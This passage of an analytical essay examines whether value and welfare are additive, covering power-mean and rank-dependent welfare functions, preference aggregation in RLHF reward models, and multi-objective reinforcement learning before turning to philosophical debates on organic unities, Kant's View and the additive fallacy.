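The u's are the utilities, which must be positive, and the w's are weights that add up to 1. The number p determines how much the function favours the worse off. The table gives an example with two equally weighted people whose utilities are 9 and 1.

| p | Name | Power mean of (9, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Utilitarian (the average) | 5 |
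| ½ | | 4 |
| 0 | Nash welfare (the geometric mean) | 3 |
| −1 | (the harmonic mean) | 1.8 |
| Tending to −∞ | Egalitarian (the minimum) | 1 |

The formula doesn't work at p = 0, so the power mean there is defined as its limit, the product of the utilities raised to their weights. Suppose two people have equal weights. If both have a utility of 4, their power mean is 4 whatever p is. If their utilities are 9 and 1, it is 4 only when p is ½, and it rises with p. So a policy maker who prefers (9, 1) to (4, 4) must have a p above ½, and one who prefers (4, 4) must have a p below it. Each such comparison narrows the range of possible values for p. The value of p also determines how gains to different people trade off. A small gain to someone at 5 counts as much as the same gain to someone at 10 if p is 1, twice as much if p is 0, and four times as much if p is −1.

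Pardeshi and colleagues prove that this kind of learning doesn't need much data. If the weights are known, the number of comparisons required grows only with the logarithm of the number of people. If the weights are unknown, it grows roughly in proportion to the number of people, multiplied by a logarithmic factor. Random errors multiply the number of comparisons required by 1/(1 − 2ρ)², where ρ is the share of comparisons labelled wrongly. This factor is about 1.6 when 10% are wrong and 25 when 40% are wrong.

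These guarantees mean that, with enough data, the fitted function will predict the policy maker's choices almost as well as the best power mean. But if the policy maker's idea of fairness isn't a power mean, even the best one may predict badly.

### What the family assumes

For any finite p and fixed weights, a power mean ranks situations exactly as a sum over people does. The outer root 1/p only changes the scale. If p is positive, we can drop the root and rank situations by the sum of w × u^p. If p is negative, we use the sum of −w × u^p, and if p is zero, the sum of w × log u. Each person's term depends only on that person's utility, so the welfare function is separable between people whatever finite value of p is fitted. Fitting p only chooses the curve in a prioritarian sum (or, if p is above 1, a sum that favours the better off).

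The egalitarian rule from the previous section, with weights of 3, 2 and 1, shows what the algorithm would miss. Suppose a policy maker who follows it makes two choices about Ann, Bob and Carol:

- With Carol at 1, (10, 10, 1) beats (6, 17, 1), by 33 to 32.
- With Carol at 20, (6, 17, 20) beats (10, 10, 20), by 72 to 70.

Carol's score cancels in the sum that corresponds to a power mean, so no choice of p and weights can match both decisions. An algorithm that allows for noise will treat at least one of them as a mistake.

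The experiments of Pardeshi and colleagues could not have revealed this problem, because their simulated policy maker satisfied separability by construction. They used utility functions that earlier researchers had estimated for 18 people involved with a US food donation service, including donors, volunteers and recipients. They then simulated the policy maker by choosing a p (2.72 in one experiment, −1.62 in another), calculating power means and adding noise. Their algorithm recovered the weights and p increasingly well as the data grew and the noise shrank, although its estimates of p varied more in the second experiment. Pardeshi and colleagues acknowledge that their work covers only power means and that imitating a decision maker with a misspecified model raises ethical questions. They argue that this risk is smaller because power means are based on natural axioms.

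### Where the axioms come from

They cite work by the computer scientist Cyrus Cousins for that basis, and mention monotonicity, symmetry and scale invariance as examples of the axioms. The 3-2-1 rule also satisfies those three, so they are not enough to single out power means. The full list in Cousins (2021), *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning*, also includes *independence of unconcerned agents*, which is another name for separability between people. Together with continuity and the axioms above, it implies that welfare is an increasing function of a sum of powers or logarithms.

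Scale invariance then limits the curve by requiring that multiplying everyone's utility by the same number never change a ranking. This excludes some prioritarian views. The curve −1/(w + 1) from the previous section ranks (10, 10) above (6, 17), but when every utility is divided by 100, it ranks (0.06, 0.17) above (0.1, 0.1). A power mean would keep the original ranking.

Cousins considers additive separability as an alternative axiom but does not adopt it, calling it "rather heavy-handed" and supposedly convenient for economists. Yet Cousins finds that the additive family and the power means rank situations identically, and objects only to the scale of the additive scores. If everyone has a utility of 10, every power mean is 10, while the additive score is 100 for p = 2 and −0.1 for p = −1. An error of 0.1 in estimated welfare therefore means something different for each p in the additive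 family. This is a good reason for a statistician to prefer power means, but it does not affect whether people's contributions are independent.

The difference in scale does matter for gambles. Compare a certain (4, 4) with an even chance of (1, 1) or (9, 9). Averaging the geometric means gives 4 for the first option and 5 for the second, while averaging the logarithms favours the first. Pardeshi and colleagues use only comparisons between outcomes that are certain, and we can't infer from those which of the two options a policy maker would accept.

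For finite p, a power mean ranks outcomes by a sum over individuals, even when it is written with a penalty for inequality that seems to compare people with one another. Cousins shows that each power mean equals average utility multiplied by (1 − I), where I is a measure of inequality called the Atkinson index.

### A family that could show interactions

Rank-dependent functions don't have this limitation. *Online Social Welfare Function-based Resource Allocation* (2026) describes the *Gini* family, in which the lowest utility gets the largest weight, the second lowest gets the next largest, and so on. Equal weights give the utilitarian total, and putting all the weight on the worst-off person gives the minimum. The 3-2-1 rule lies between these two. Cousins leaves such functions aside because they must violate at least one of the axioms.

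Economists already use rank-dependent welfare functions to choose policies. *Policy Learning with α-Expected Welfare* (2025) describes one such proposal, by Kitagawa and Tetenov. In the standard Gini version, a person's weight falls linearly with rank, from twice the average weight for the worst-off person to zero for the best-off.

Standard linear methods can estimate rank weights, because welfare is a weighted sum of the utilities once they are sorted from lowest to highest. A researcher could fit both rank weights and power means and see which predicts new decisions better. The most informative data would be pairs of choices like those about Ann and Bob, in which only Carol's level changes. If a policy maker reliably reverses the ranking when Carol's level changes, no power mean with finite p can describe those choices. Power means are still the usual choice, however. *Optimal Voting*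 (2026), for example, uses them as its general family of welfare functions.

### Adding up users in RLHF

In RLHF, developers also combine many people's preferences by fitting a single reward model to comparisons from many users, although they rarely call the result a welfare function. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) uses Harsanyi's theorem to justify the population's average utility as the proper target, and shows that the standard method misses it.

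Their example has two kinds of user and two responses, A and B. A is better than B by 1 unit for 70% of users and worse by M units for the other 30%. If M is 10, the average utility of A relative to B is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 10 = −2.3, so B is much better. But the reward model only learns from choices. In the usual model of noisy choice, users in the majority pick A 73% of the time, and users in the minority almost never do. Overall, users pick A in 0.7 × 73%, or about 51%, of comparisons, so the reward model gives A a slightly higher score. Increasing M further makes almost no difference, because the minority already almost never picks A.

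For each pair of responses, the standard method still adds up each user's probability of preferring the first response, which depends only on that user's own utilities. The probability levels off as a preference gets stronger, so strong preferences count for less than they would in a sum of utilities. Siththaranjan and colleagues, whom Aouad and colleagues cite, showed that across many responses this amounts to the Borda count, a voting rule that also sums over voters. The dispute is about which score each user should contribute, and neither side proposes that one user's score should depend on how well the AI system serves the others.

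Aouad and colleagues propose fitting the reward model to predict which response wins each comparison, without trying to match how often it wins. They prove that this recovers the ranking by average utility if users' utilities are spread symmetrically around the average. The utilities in the 70/30 example aren't symmetric, and their method would choose A there too, since A wins a majority of comparisons. No method can recover average utility from such data in general.

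The test of this method used 200 simulated people, built from real Americans' survey answers, and 43,834 pairs of responses. A language model estimated how likely each simulated person was to prefer each response. The method reduced the angle between the estimated and true average preferences from about 63° to 41°, and the share of pairs ranked wrongly from roughly 13% to less than 8%. Symmetry did not hold exactly in this data, so the method tolerates some departure from it. The "true" preferences are the average of the simulated people's utilities, so the test assumes that averaging is right. The test also measures the strength of people's preferences by how consistently they choose, so someone who cares a great deal but finds a choice difficult would count for little.

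The average is also easier to estimate than the alternatives. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) proves that, when utilities are linear in a response's features, average welfare can be estimated by asking each voter a single question, given enough voters. It warns that maximising this average can produce very unequal outcomes when preferences are diverse, and suggests also estimating the spread of utilities to adjust for inequality. With a penalty on that spread, welfare would no longer be a sum of separate terms for each voter, because each voter's effect on the spread depends on the average of the others.

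### Several objectives, and when to combine them

The same choice between a weighted sum and a curve arises when a single agent has several objectives. Suppose a taxi serves two groups of passengers and earns separate points for each group. A weighted sum adds the points at a fixed exchange rate. If we want both groups to get reasonable service, we might multiply their points instead, but then we have to decide when to multiply.

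The table compares three ways for the taxi to behave over two steps.

| Behaviour | Multiply at each step, then add | Multiply the totals | Multiply the average totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternate: (10, 0), then (0, 10) | 0 + 0 = 0 | 10 × 10 = 100 | 10 × 10 = 100 |
| Compromise: (4, 4) twice | 16 + 16 = 32 | 8 × 8 = 64 | 8 × 8 = 64 |
| Toss a coin, then serve one group twice | 0 | 0 | 10 × 10 = 100 |

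Compromising is best if we score each step, but alternating beats it if we score the totals. The coin toss gives totals of (20, 0) or (0, 20), each of which scores zero, but its average totals score as well as those from alternating. An unweighted sum gives 20 for alternating and the coin toss and 16 for compromising at whichever stage we apply it, because we can add over objectives and over time in either order.

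The product of the totals isn't a sum over steps. If two steps give rewards (a₁, b₁) and (a₂, b₂), the product of the totals is a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + a₁b₂ + a₂b₁. The first two terms are the step-by-step scores. The last two combine rewards from different steps, and they account for all 100 of the alternating taxi's points. Serving the second group at step 2 is worth more because the taxi served the first group at step 1.

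Each way of scoring suits some problems. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with exposure to toxic substances. A large dose in one day can injure a worker immediately, while smaller doses can build up and cause harm over a month or over years. In the paper's simulation, three workers with different skill levels share three tasks for 30 days, and harm rises steeply around a dose of 25 in a day or 400 in a month.

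When the algorithm used only daily doses, it kept each worker on the task that matched their skill. The most skilled worker received about 17.5 units a day before random variation, below the daily threshold but 525 over the month. When it used monthly totals, it rotated the workers and kept everyone near 400, but daily doses sometimes exceeded the threshold. When it used long-run averages, it protected two workers and sacrificed the least skilled one.

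Mertens and colleagues then combined all three timescales, and the algorithm gave the least skilled worker the most dangerous task even more often. They suggest that the problem may be too hard to keep everybody safe. The utility function also contributes, since it adds up one score per worker at each timescale. The harm curve flattens out at high doses, so once a worker is far above the threshold, further exposure adds almost no harm to the score, and the other two workers' safety makes up for it. The experiment is a small illustration with three runs per method, but it shows that putting a curve inside a sum does not guarantee fairness, because the result depends on the curve's shape.

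### Turning totals back into steps

Standard reinforcement learning needs a reward at every step. *AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) provides one for objectives that depend on totals. It adds the points earned so far to the description of the agent's situation, then rewards each step by how much it raises the score of the totals. In the taxi example, alternating earns 0 at the first step and 100 at the second, while compromising earns 16 and then 64 − 16 = 48. These rewards add up to 100 and 64, the scores of the final totals.

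This redescription works for any smooth function of the totals, but the agent must now learn what to do for each combination of place and past earnings, and a fixed dataset may not cover many of those combinations. The method also cannot remove a curve applied to average totals, because the value of an action then depends on what the agent does across all its possible trajectories. AETDICE handles that curve separately, by optimising how often the agent visits each situation.

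In a simulated taxi task, the two kinds of scoring produced the behaviours in the table. When AETDICE applied the curve to each trip's totals, the taxi consistently served both groups, but when it applied the curve to the averages, the taxi served only one group per trip and varied which one. The difference might matter a lot to a passenger who uses the service once.

A second experiment trained a simulated walking robot to maximise a ratio of speed to energy use. With a heavy emphasis on saving energy, the robot crouched and fell over in 21.3% of trials. After Kim and colleagues added a term for staying upright, with a penalty that grows steeply near a threshold, the robot fell in 1.7%. This improvement isn't evidence against sums, because it came from adding a missing objective, and the new objective was itself a sum of logarithms.

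### Are weighted sums good enough?

Weighted sums have practical advantages, and *Projection Optimization* (Xiong and Singh, 2025) reports that nearly all earlier work on RLHF with several objectives uses them. Suppose a developer has already trained one language model to be helpful and another to be safe. The developer can then calculate the best model for a weighted sum of the two rewards, and can change the weights, without any new training. To find the combined model's probability for a response, the developer raises each model's probability to the power of its weight, multiplies the two results, and rescales so that the probabilities of all responses add up to 1. If the helpful model gives two responses probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the safe model gives them 0.2 and 0.8, and both weights are 0.5, the combined model gives them 0.6 and 0.4.

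This shortcut fails for other power means, but Xiong and Singh show that a curved objective can be broken into a series of weighted sums. Their algorithm sets a target for the combined score and chooses the next weights based on the direction in which the current rewards fall short of it. Once there is a model for each objective, one version needs almost no further training. Convenience is therefore a weaker reason to use a fixed weighted sum than it used to be.

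Some good options are also never chosen by maximizing a weighted sum, whatever the weights. If the taxi can earn (10, 0), (0, 10) or (4, 4) at a step, maximizing a weighted sum never selects (4, 4), because it scores 4 times the total weight and at least one of the other two always scores 5 times the total weight or more.

Weights are easy to explain, since each pair sets an exchange rate. But a fixed rate must hold at every level, so another trip counts as much for a group that already has excellent service as for a group that has none. A curve lets the rate change, and we can still report the rate at the solution. *FairDICE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025), an earlier method that applies a curve to average totals, calculates these rates during training. In a maze with three goals, maximising the sum of the three returns sent the agent to the nearest goal. FairDICE maximised the sum of their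 logarithms and visited the goals almost equally, with a total return only slightly lower, at 0.082 compared with 0.086. On five simulated robot tasks, it matched or beat the best of 30 sets of fixed weights.

A sum of logarithms is additive across objectives, although the FairDICE paper describes such goals as "non-additive". The sum is neither linear nor additive across steps, but an agent that maximises it will still trade the first objective against the second without regard to the third.

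The paper also shows that the right exchange rates may not be enough to find the right behaviour. In its example, one action earns (1, 4) and the other (3, 1). The sum of logarithms is highest when the agent takes the first action 58% of the time, which gives average returns of 1.83 and 2.75. The exchange rates at that point are 0.545 and 0.364. With these as fixed weights, both actions score 2.0, so every mixture of them scores the same. When training also penalises behaviour that strays from the dataset, the fixed weights do lead to the same policy as the sum of logarithms. But a developer would have to know those weights in advance, and they depend on the solution.

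## Virtue and happiness

The parts in a sum can also be features of a single situation, such as a person's virtue and happiness. Suppose happiness makes the situation better if the person is virtuous and worse if the person is vicious. Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, calls this Kant's View and takes the example from the philosopher Graham Oddie. The table illustrates this view with numbers.

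| | Happy | Unhappy | Gain from happiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtuous | 10 | 2 | +8 |
| Vicious | −5 | −1 | −4 |

If value were a score for character plus a score for happiness, any three of the four values would fix the fourth. Happiness lowers the value from −1 to −5 when the person is vicious, so it would have to lower it by the same amount, from 2 to −2, when the person is virtuous. The actual value is 10, which makes the interaction 12. No change of scale can remove this interaction, because happiness raises the value in one case and lowers it in the other.

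The scores measure how good the situation is, not how well off the person is. On this view, a villain's happiness makes the world worse even though it makes the villain better off.

### Moore's organic unities

In "The Subject-Matter of Ethics", the first chapter of *Principia Ethica*, Moore (1903) warned philosophers not to assume that the intrinsic value of a whole equals the sum of the intrinsic values of its parts. Intrinsic value is the value that something has in itself, apart from its effects. A whole is an organic unity if its intrinsic value differs from that sum.

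Moore's first example is the awareness of a beautiful object. He thought this awareness very valuable, but a beautiful object that nobody is aware of has little or no value. Awareness by itself can't be worth much either, because we are aware of dull things all the time and little of value results. The two small values don't add up to the large one, so the combination must matter.

In *The Ideal*, the last chapter of the same book, Moore discusses people who enjoy the pain of others. He argues that the victim's pain is not the only thing that makes cruelty bad. He thinks that more delight in the same amount of pain makes things worse, and the cruel state of mind seems to him just as odious if the pain is imaginary. If pleasure always added something good, more delight would be an improvement, so Moore concludes that pleasure can make a bad state of mind worse.

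Moore thinks that adding pain to an evil state of mind can make the whole less bad, and he defends retributive punishment on this ground. The pain is still an evil, so too much of it can outweigh the improvement. The bottom row of the table follows this pattern. Neither situation is good, but the unhappy villain scores −1 and the happy one −5.

### Do the parts change?

The philosopher Thomas Hurka distinguishes two ways of understanding such cases. Either the parts keep their values and the combination adds or subtracts value, or the parts change in value when they come together.

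Moore thought that a part has the same value whatever whole it belongs to. In *Organic Unities*, Heathwood (2013) traces this view to Moore's belief that a thing's intrinsic value depends only on what the thing is like in itself. A sadist's pleasure may be exactly like the pleasure of someone who has heard good news about a friend. The two pleasures must then be equally good, so Moore has to place the difference in value in the wholes they belong to. He called it a paradox that a part of a valuable whole may have no value of its own. But he thought it a mistake to infer that the part must be valuable because the whole is, just as it would be a mistake to infer that each stone in a pair is two in number because the pair is.

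Kant, by contrast, held that happiness is good only in someone with a good will. Korsgaard (1983), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, argues that philosophers confuse whether we value something as an end or as a means with whether its goodness depends on anything outside it. If we keep these questions apart, happiness can be good as an end and still depend on virtue for its goodness. Dancy (2003), in *Are there organic unities?*, holds that even intrinsic value can change with the context.

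The table below applies both approaches to virtue and happiness. Moore's approach gives virtue +4, vice −4, happiness +2 and unhappiness −2 in every case, then adds an amount for the combination. The contextual approach uses the same values for virtue and vice but lets the values of happiness and unhappiness vary with the combination.

| | Fixed parts, plus the combination | Changing parts | Total |
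|---|---|---|---|
| Virtuous, happy | 4 + 2, plus 4 | 4 + 6 | 10 |
| Virtuous, unhappy | 4 − 2, plus 0 | 4 − 2 | 2 |
| Vicious, unhappy | −4 − 2, plus 5 | −4 + 3 | −1 |
| Vicious, happy | −4 + 2, minus 3 | −4 − 1 | −5 |

We can convert one approach into the other by counting the amount for the combination as part of the value of happiness or unhappiness. This works whatever the numbers are, so people who disagree about the parts can always agree about the totals, which are all someone needs to decide whether to make a villain happy.

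Philosophers have nevertheless argued about which approach is simpler. Campbell Brown claims in *Two Kinds of Holism about Values* (2007) that letting a thing's value change with its context multiplies values needlessly. According to Fletcher's *Brown and Moore's Value Invariabilism vs Dancy's Variabilism* (2010), Brown's complaint is that once we know what something is worth as a whole, we have no use for a further value that it has as a part. Fletcher replies that Moore's approach is no simpler, using the example of A's pleasure in believing that B admires A. Dancy can say that this pleasure is good if B does admire A and bad if B loathes A. Moore instead has to evaluate two larger wholes, pleasure with admiration and pleasure with loathing, plus another whole for every further context in which Dancy would assign a different value.

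A better objection to changing values is that we can't tell which part's value has changed. The table gives happiness a worth of −1 in a vicious person, but we could get the same totals by keeping happiness at +2 and saying that vice is worth −7 in a happy person and +1 in an unhappy one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Atomism/Holism about Value* asks why, in cruelty, the pain should make the pleasure bad rather than the pleasure making the pain worse. Moore doesn't have to answer this, because he attributes the badness to the combination.

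The contextual approach can also disguise a failure of separability. Suppose a picture is better than a piece of music, but a picture and a piece of music together are better than two pictures, because variety is good. Adding a picture to both sides seems to reverse the ranking. Carlson (2016) points out that a contextualist can deny this by saying that the music is worth more when it accompanies a picture, so in that setting it was already better than a second picture.

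### The additive fallacy

Moral philosophers often test whether a feature matters by comparing two cases that differ in nothing else. James Rachels used this method in 1975 against the view that killing is worse than letting die. In one case, a man drowns his cousin; in the other, a man sets out to drown his cousin, finds him already drowning, and stands by while he dies. Neither man seems to act worse than the other. Rachels concludes that the bare difference between killing and letting die has no moral importance, and therefore can't make active euthanasia worse than passive euthanasia.

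Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, objects to this style of reasoning. According to Brown, Kagan calls these "contrast arguments" and thinks they rest on a hidden assumption that value is additive. Even if the difference between killing and letting die doesn't matter in the drowning cases, it follows that it never matters only if its effect doesn't depend on the other features of a case. Both men in the drowning cases want their cousin dead, and perhaps that motive makes each of them so bad that the method no longer matters, although it would matter between two doctors who both mean well.

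The same reasoning goes wrong for happiness. Someone who compared only virtuous people would find that happiness adds 8 and expect the same in a villain, where it subtracts 4. A matched pair can still refute a universal claim. If Rachels is right about the two men, killing is not *always* worse than letting die. But to show that the difference between killing and letting die never matters, he would need other pairs, or a reason to think there is no interaction.

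### Why naive additivity fails

Contrast arguments seem to rely on a simple principle: the value of "X and Y" is the value of X plus the value of Y. Brown calls this *naive additivity*. If v stands for value, it says that

v(X and Y) = v(X) + v(Y).

Oddie showed that this can't be true in general unless nothing has any value. Let Y be the same as X. "Happy and happy" says no more than "happy", so

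v(X) = v(X and X) = v(X) + v(X) = 2v(X).

Zero is the only number that equals its own double. Since X could be any description, including "virtuous and happy", everything has a value of zero.

The argument counts X twice, just as the flat-hunter counted a short commute twice by treating it as separate from a good location. Brown argues that "virtuous" and "happy" also overlap, though less obviously. He treats one description as part of another if it follows from it. "Virtuous or happy" follows from both "virtuous" and "happy", so it is part of both. If we add the values of "virtuous" and "happy", we count "virtuous or happy" twice.

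Brown's repair is to add only parts that don't overlap:

v(X and Y) = v(X) + v(if X, then Y).

Here "if X, then Y" means only that X is false or Y is true. It is what remains of "X and Y" once we remove everything that already follows from X. If Y is the same as X, the statement becomes "if X, then X", which is trivially true. The formula gives it a value of zero and leaves the value of X unchanged.

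### Values for denials

Brown's main result is that this kind of additivity does not constrain the values of complete situations. Whatever values we choose for them, including those given by Kant's View, we can find values for the parts that add up correctly.

The smallest parts are the denials of the four situations. For example, "not both virtuous and happy" rules out one and leaves the other three possible. To find the value of a denial, we add up the values of all four situations, divide by three, and subtract the value of the situation it denies. The total here is 10 + 2 − 1 − 5 = 6, and a third of that is 2, so the denial of the first situation is worth 2 − 10 = −8.

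| Situation | Its value | Value of its denial | Sum of the other three denials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtuous, happy | 10 | −8 | 0 + 3 + 7 = 10 |
| Virtuous, unhappy | 2 | 0 | −8 + 3 + 7 = 2 |
| Vicious, unhappy | −1 | 3 | −8 + 0 + 7 = −1 |
| Vicious, happy | −5 | 7 | −8 + 0 + 3 = −5 |

Each situation contains the denials of the other three. Someone who is virtuous and happy is not both virtuous and unhappy, not both vicious and unhappy, and not both vicious and happy. Together, these three facts leave only one possibility. The last column shows the sum of their values, which always equals the value of the original situation.

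The result doesn't depend on the particular values chosen. All four denials together are worth 2, and a situation's own denial is worth 2 minus the value of the situation, so the other three denials together are worth the same as the situation. Brown proves the same for any finite number of situations greater than one, dividing the situations' total value by one less than that number.

A larger part's value is the sum of the values of the denials it contains. "Virtuous" rules out both vicious situations, so it is worth 3 + 7 = 10. "Happy" rules out both unhappy ones, so it is worth 0 + 3 = 3. "Virtuous and happy" is worth 10 rather than 13, because both sums include the 3 for "not both vicious and unhappy", which is equivalent to "virtuous or happy" and should be counted only once.

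The contrast argument fails because we add different parts, with different values, when we say that a virtuous person is happy and when we say that a vicious person is happy. In the first case we add "if virtuous, then happy" to "virtuous", and in the second we add "if vicious, then happy" to "vicious".

| Start with | Add | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Virtuous (10) | If virtuous, then happy (0) | 10 |
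| Virtuous (10) | If virtuous, then unhappy (−8) | 2 |
| Vicious (−8) | If vicious, then happy (3) | −5 |
| Vicious (−8) | If vicious, then unhappy (7) | −1 |

Brown suggests that Kagan's fallacy should be called the *naive* additive fallacy. This changes the account of the error, but it doesn't help Rachels. His argument works only if the difference between killing and letting die counts for the same amount in every setting, and Brown's additivity doesn't imply that it does.

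Additivity implies slightly more when combined with other principles. Some philosophers think that a description and its denial must have opposite values, so if one is worth 5, the other is worth −5. Together with Brown's additivity, this implies that the values of the four situations add up to zero. Ours add up to 6, but we can subtract 1.5 from each without changing the differences between them, so the extra principle affects only where we put the zero.

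### Parts that can exist on their own

A value of −8 for "not both virtuous and happy" is hard to interpret. Brown doesn't think we need to, because such a description can't be true by itself. It is true only because the person is virtuous and unhappy, vicious and happy, or vicious and unhappy, and we care which. He calls such parts *incomplete*. In his example, someone asks whether you want it to be true that you either win the lottery or are killed. Your answer will presumably depend on which would happen.

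"Happy" is also an incomplete description, since a happy person is either virtuous or not. Suppose we can make somebody happy but don't know whether they are virtuous. If p is the probability that they are, the expected gain is 8p − 4(1 − p), which is positive when p is more than a third. This calculation uses only the values of the four complete situations, without a separate value for happiness. A single intrinsic value for happiness couldn't replace it, because the expected gain depends on p.

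Brown concludes that additivity is significant only where at least some parts are *complete*, meaning that they can exist on their own. Half a painting is complete, since we could cut the painting down the middle and hang each half in a separate room. If the painting is good because its two halves contrast, we could find that neither half is worth much alone. We can't choose the values of the halves to make them add up to the value of the whole painting, and their sum may well differ from it. Brown thinks that such organic unities may be quite common among material objects.

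(A painter also has a practical reason to value the parts, since a bad painting with one good corner can be cropped down to the corner. And completeness is not limited to physical things. A singer can perform the vocal part of a song without the band.)

### A list chosen in advance

Brown's result is compatible with Kant's View failing the two-by-two test, because the test uses a narrower idea of a part. The test allows only one score for character and one for happiness. Brown also allows scores for descriptions that mention both features, such as "if vicious, then unhappy". Scores of this kind can always account for an interaction between character and happiness.

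Oddie's answer to his paradox is closer to the test. He requires a list of at least two features that can occur in every combination and that together settle everything that matters. Each situation gets one score from each feature, so nothing is counted twice. Value is additive if, for at least one such list, the scores add up to the value of each situation. Character and happiness fail as a list, but Oddie proposes character and desert instead. People get what they deserve if they are virtuous and happy or vicious and unhappy.

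| | Gets what is deserved | Does not | Gain from desert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtuous | 10 | 2 | +8 |
| Vicious | −1 | −5 | +4 |

The gain no longer changes sign, so a sum can reproduce the ranking. Brown's scores for the same ranking, 6, 4, 2 and 0, give a gain of 2 in both rows. But our original numbers still have an interaction of 4, and replacing them with Brown's would change decisions under uncertainty. With his scores, making a person of unknown character happy is an improvement only if the probability of virtue is above a half, whereas with ours the threshold is a third. The only other pair of yes-or-no features for these four situations is happiness and desert, and with that pair the gain changes sign again, since desert is worth 15 to a happy person and −3 to an unhappy one.

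Oddie's version of additivity also rules out the view that only the combination of virtue and happiness has value and the other three situations are equally worthless, since no list of two features can produce one high score and three equal low ones. Brown objects that the requirement is arbitrary. If exactly five situations differ in value, no suitable list exists, because the number of combinations has to be a product of smaller whole numbers and five is prime.

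This objection is good if the question is whether value is additive in some absolute sense, but weaker if we want to know whether two particular features contribute independently. Rachels's readers want to know about killing and letting die, not about every possible way of dividing up the cases. Their question determines the list of features, and if additivity fails, those features interact.

### Adding desert

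Wolfgang Schwarz, who gave the flat-hunting example, holds in *Is value additive?*, a 2022 blog post, that the value of a complete situation is the sum of the values of whatever ultimately matters in it. If a sum seems to fail, he thinks we have left something out. For example, he likes cycling and likes listening to music, but doesn't like doing both at once, because he also cares about being able to focus on what he is doing. In the same way, he thinks that anyone who wants virtuous people to be happy and vicious people to be unhappy presumably cares about people getting what they deserve. He would therefore keep happiness in the sum and add desert as a separate value.

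This works exactly with our numbers. The total is −7, plus 9 if the person is virtuous, 2 if they are happy, and 6 if they get what they deserve.

| | Sum | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Virtuous, happy | −7 + 9 + 2 + 6 | 10 |
| Virtuous, unhappy | −7 + 9 | 2 |
| Vicious, unhappy | −7 + 6 | −1 |
| Vicious, happy | −7 + 2 | −5 |

Happiness is now worth 2 in everybody. Desert adds 6 when the happy person is virtuous and subtracts 6 when the happy person is vicious, which gives the original gains of 8 and −4. This seems a more natural account than Brown's denials, since each part is something a person might care about.

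Schwarz treats additivity as a rule for describing values, not as a discovery about value. Under this rule, we keep revising the list of what matters until the sum works, and if all else fails, we can treat the complete situation as the only thing that matters. *Atomism About Value* (Alm 2004) makes a stronger claim. It calls a feature *morally fundamental* in a context if no other fact about value determines what it contributes there, and argues that such features contribute the same amount everywhere. On that definition, if happiness is good only because it is deserved, happiness isn't fundamental.

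Schwarz says that the real constraint is separability, and relies on the theorem that separable value can be written as a sum, given some technical assumptions. But we can't apply separability to virtue, happiness and desert in the table. Any two of them determine the third, so a person's happiness can't change while both virtue and desert stay fixed, and no pair of situations could violate separability. The sum works simply because it has four adjustable numbers and four situations to match.

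A comment under the post raises a related problem. The theorem assumes that the values of a part have no gaps, so that improvements in one part can be matched against improvements in another. But if we treat desert and happiness together as one part, and the happiness of deserving people always matters more than that of undeserving people, the possible values may fall into two groups with a gap between them. Schwarz agrees that the assumption might fail, but he suspects that we could fill the gap by considering more possible situations.

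### Does happiness alone have a value?

Another way to avoid organic unities is to deny that the troublesome part has a value at all. Zimmerman (2015), in *On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities*, considers John's pleasure that Mary is in pain. Suppose that this state is worth −10. If John's simply being pleased is worth +5, Moore has to attribute another −15 to the combination. Zimmerman rejects the +5. In his view, John's being pleased is too unspecific a state to be good, bad or neutral, because John might be enjoying a joke or somebody's agony. Zimmerman calls such states *evaluatively inadequate*. The malicious pleasure is still worth −10, but it has no parts with values of their own, so its value cannot differ from their sum.

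Zimmerman supports this by appealing to the attitudes that fit different values. If something is good, it is fitting to be glad of it for its own sake. When John enjoys Mary's pain, Zimmerman sees nothing to be glad of, not even the bare fact that John is pleased.

Zimmerman also has to avoid double counting. If John is pleased at Mary's pain, that state is worth −10. His being pleased at her pain while sitting is also worth −10, and his being pleased at her pain while sitting and smoking a cigar seems to be worth −10 too. This last state contains the other two, whose values add up to −20. Zimmerman therefore counts only *basic* values, which belong to states that have value but contain no smaller states that do, so the sitting and smoking don't affect the total.

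Noah Lemos, who defends organic unities, objects that bare pleasure can't be valueless. If we consider only that one person is pleased and another is in pain, we should surely prefer the pleasure. But if neither state has any value, we have no reason for that preference. Zimmerman answers that we prefer the pleasure for the sake of the fuller state that includes it. Nobody is merely pleased, and on a simple hedonist theory every fuller state of pleasure is good and every fuller state of pain is bad. This reply depends on hedonism, which Zimmerman assumes for the example. If malicious pleasures are bad, the fuller state may be one that we shouldn't prefer. Lemos would call this irrelevant, since he asked us to consider only the pleasure and the pain.

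Compassion is a harder case for Zimmerman. Suppose Jane is pained by Mary's pain, and that this is good. Jane's pain still seems bad in itself, and Zimmerman accepts for the sake of argument that it is. To avoid treating this as an organic unity, he suggests that the whole has another part, Jane's experiencing an appropriate emotion, whose value makes up for the pain. This is the same move as adding desert to the list. He admits he has no argument that the values balance in the right way, and says only that he knows of no good reason to deny it.

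Zimmerman also doubts that much depends on the dispute, because both sides usually give the wholes the same values. He mentions one exception, theologians who think this is the best of all possible worlds. If a bad part can make a whole better, a good and all-powerful God might have reason to allow the bad part.

### When redescription always succeeds

Broome did something similar when he counted unfairness to Bob as part of the outcome, and rewards that may depend on an agent's whole history can likewise add up to any total. In each case we keep the sum but can no longer use it to make predictions. When we added a score for character to a score for happiness, we predicted −2 for the virtuous and happy person. The prediction was wrong, and we learned from it that character and happiness interact. Brown's denials would have fitted any number in that cell, and so would the three scores for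 virtue, happiness and desert.

The parts are also no longer independent of one another. If we lower only the happy villain's score, from −5 to −8, the values of all four denials change, from −8, 0, 3 and 7 to −9, −1, 2 and 9. Brown's method doesn't save any effort either, because it needs as many values for the denials as there are situations.

Some people would also expect a sum to explain why a situation is good. Brown considers the objection that it is cheating to derive the values of the parts from the values of the wholes, and replies that he is concerned only with whether the numbers agree. He finds it implausible that a sum over descriptions explains value, because the smallest parts contain the least information and we should evaluate things with more information rather than less.

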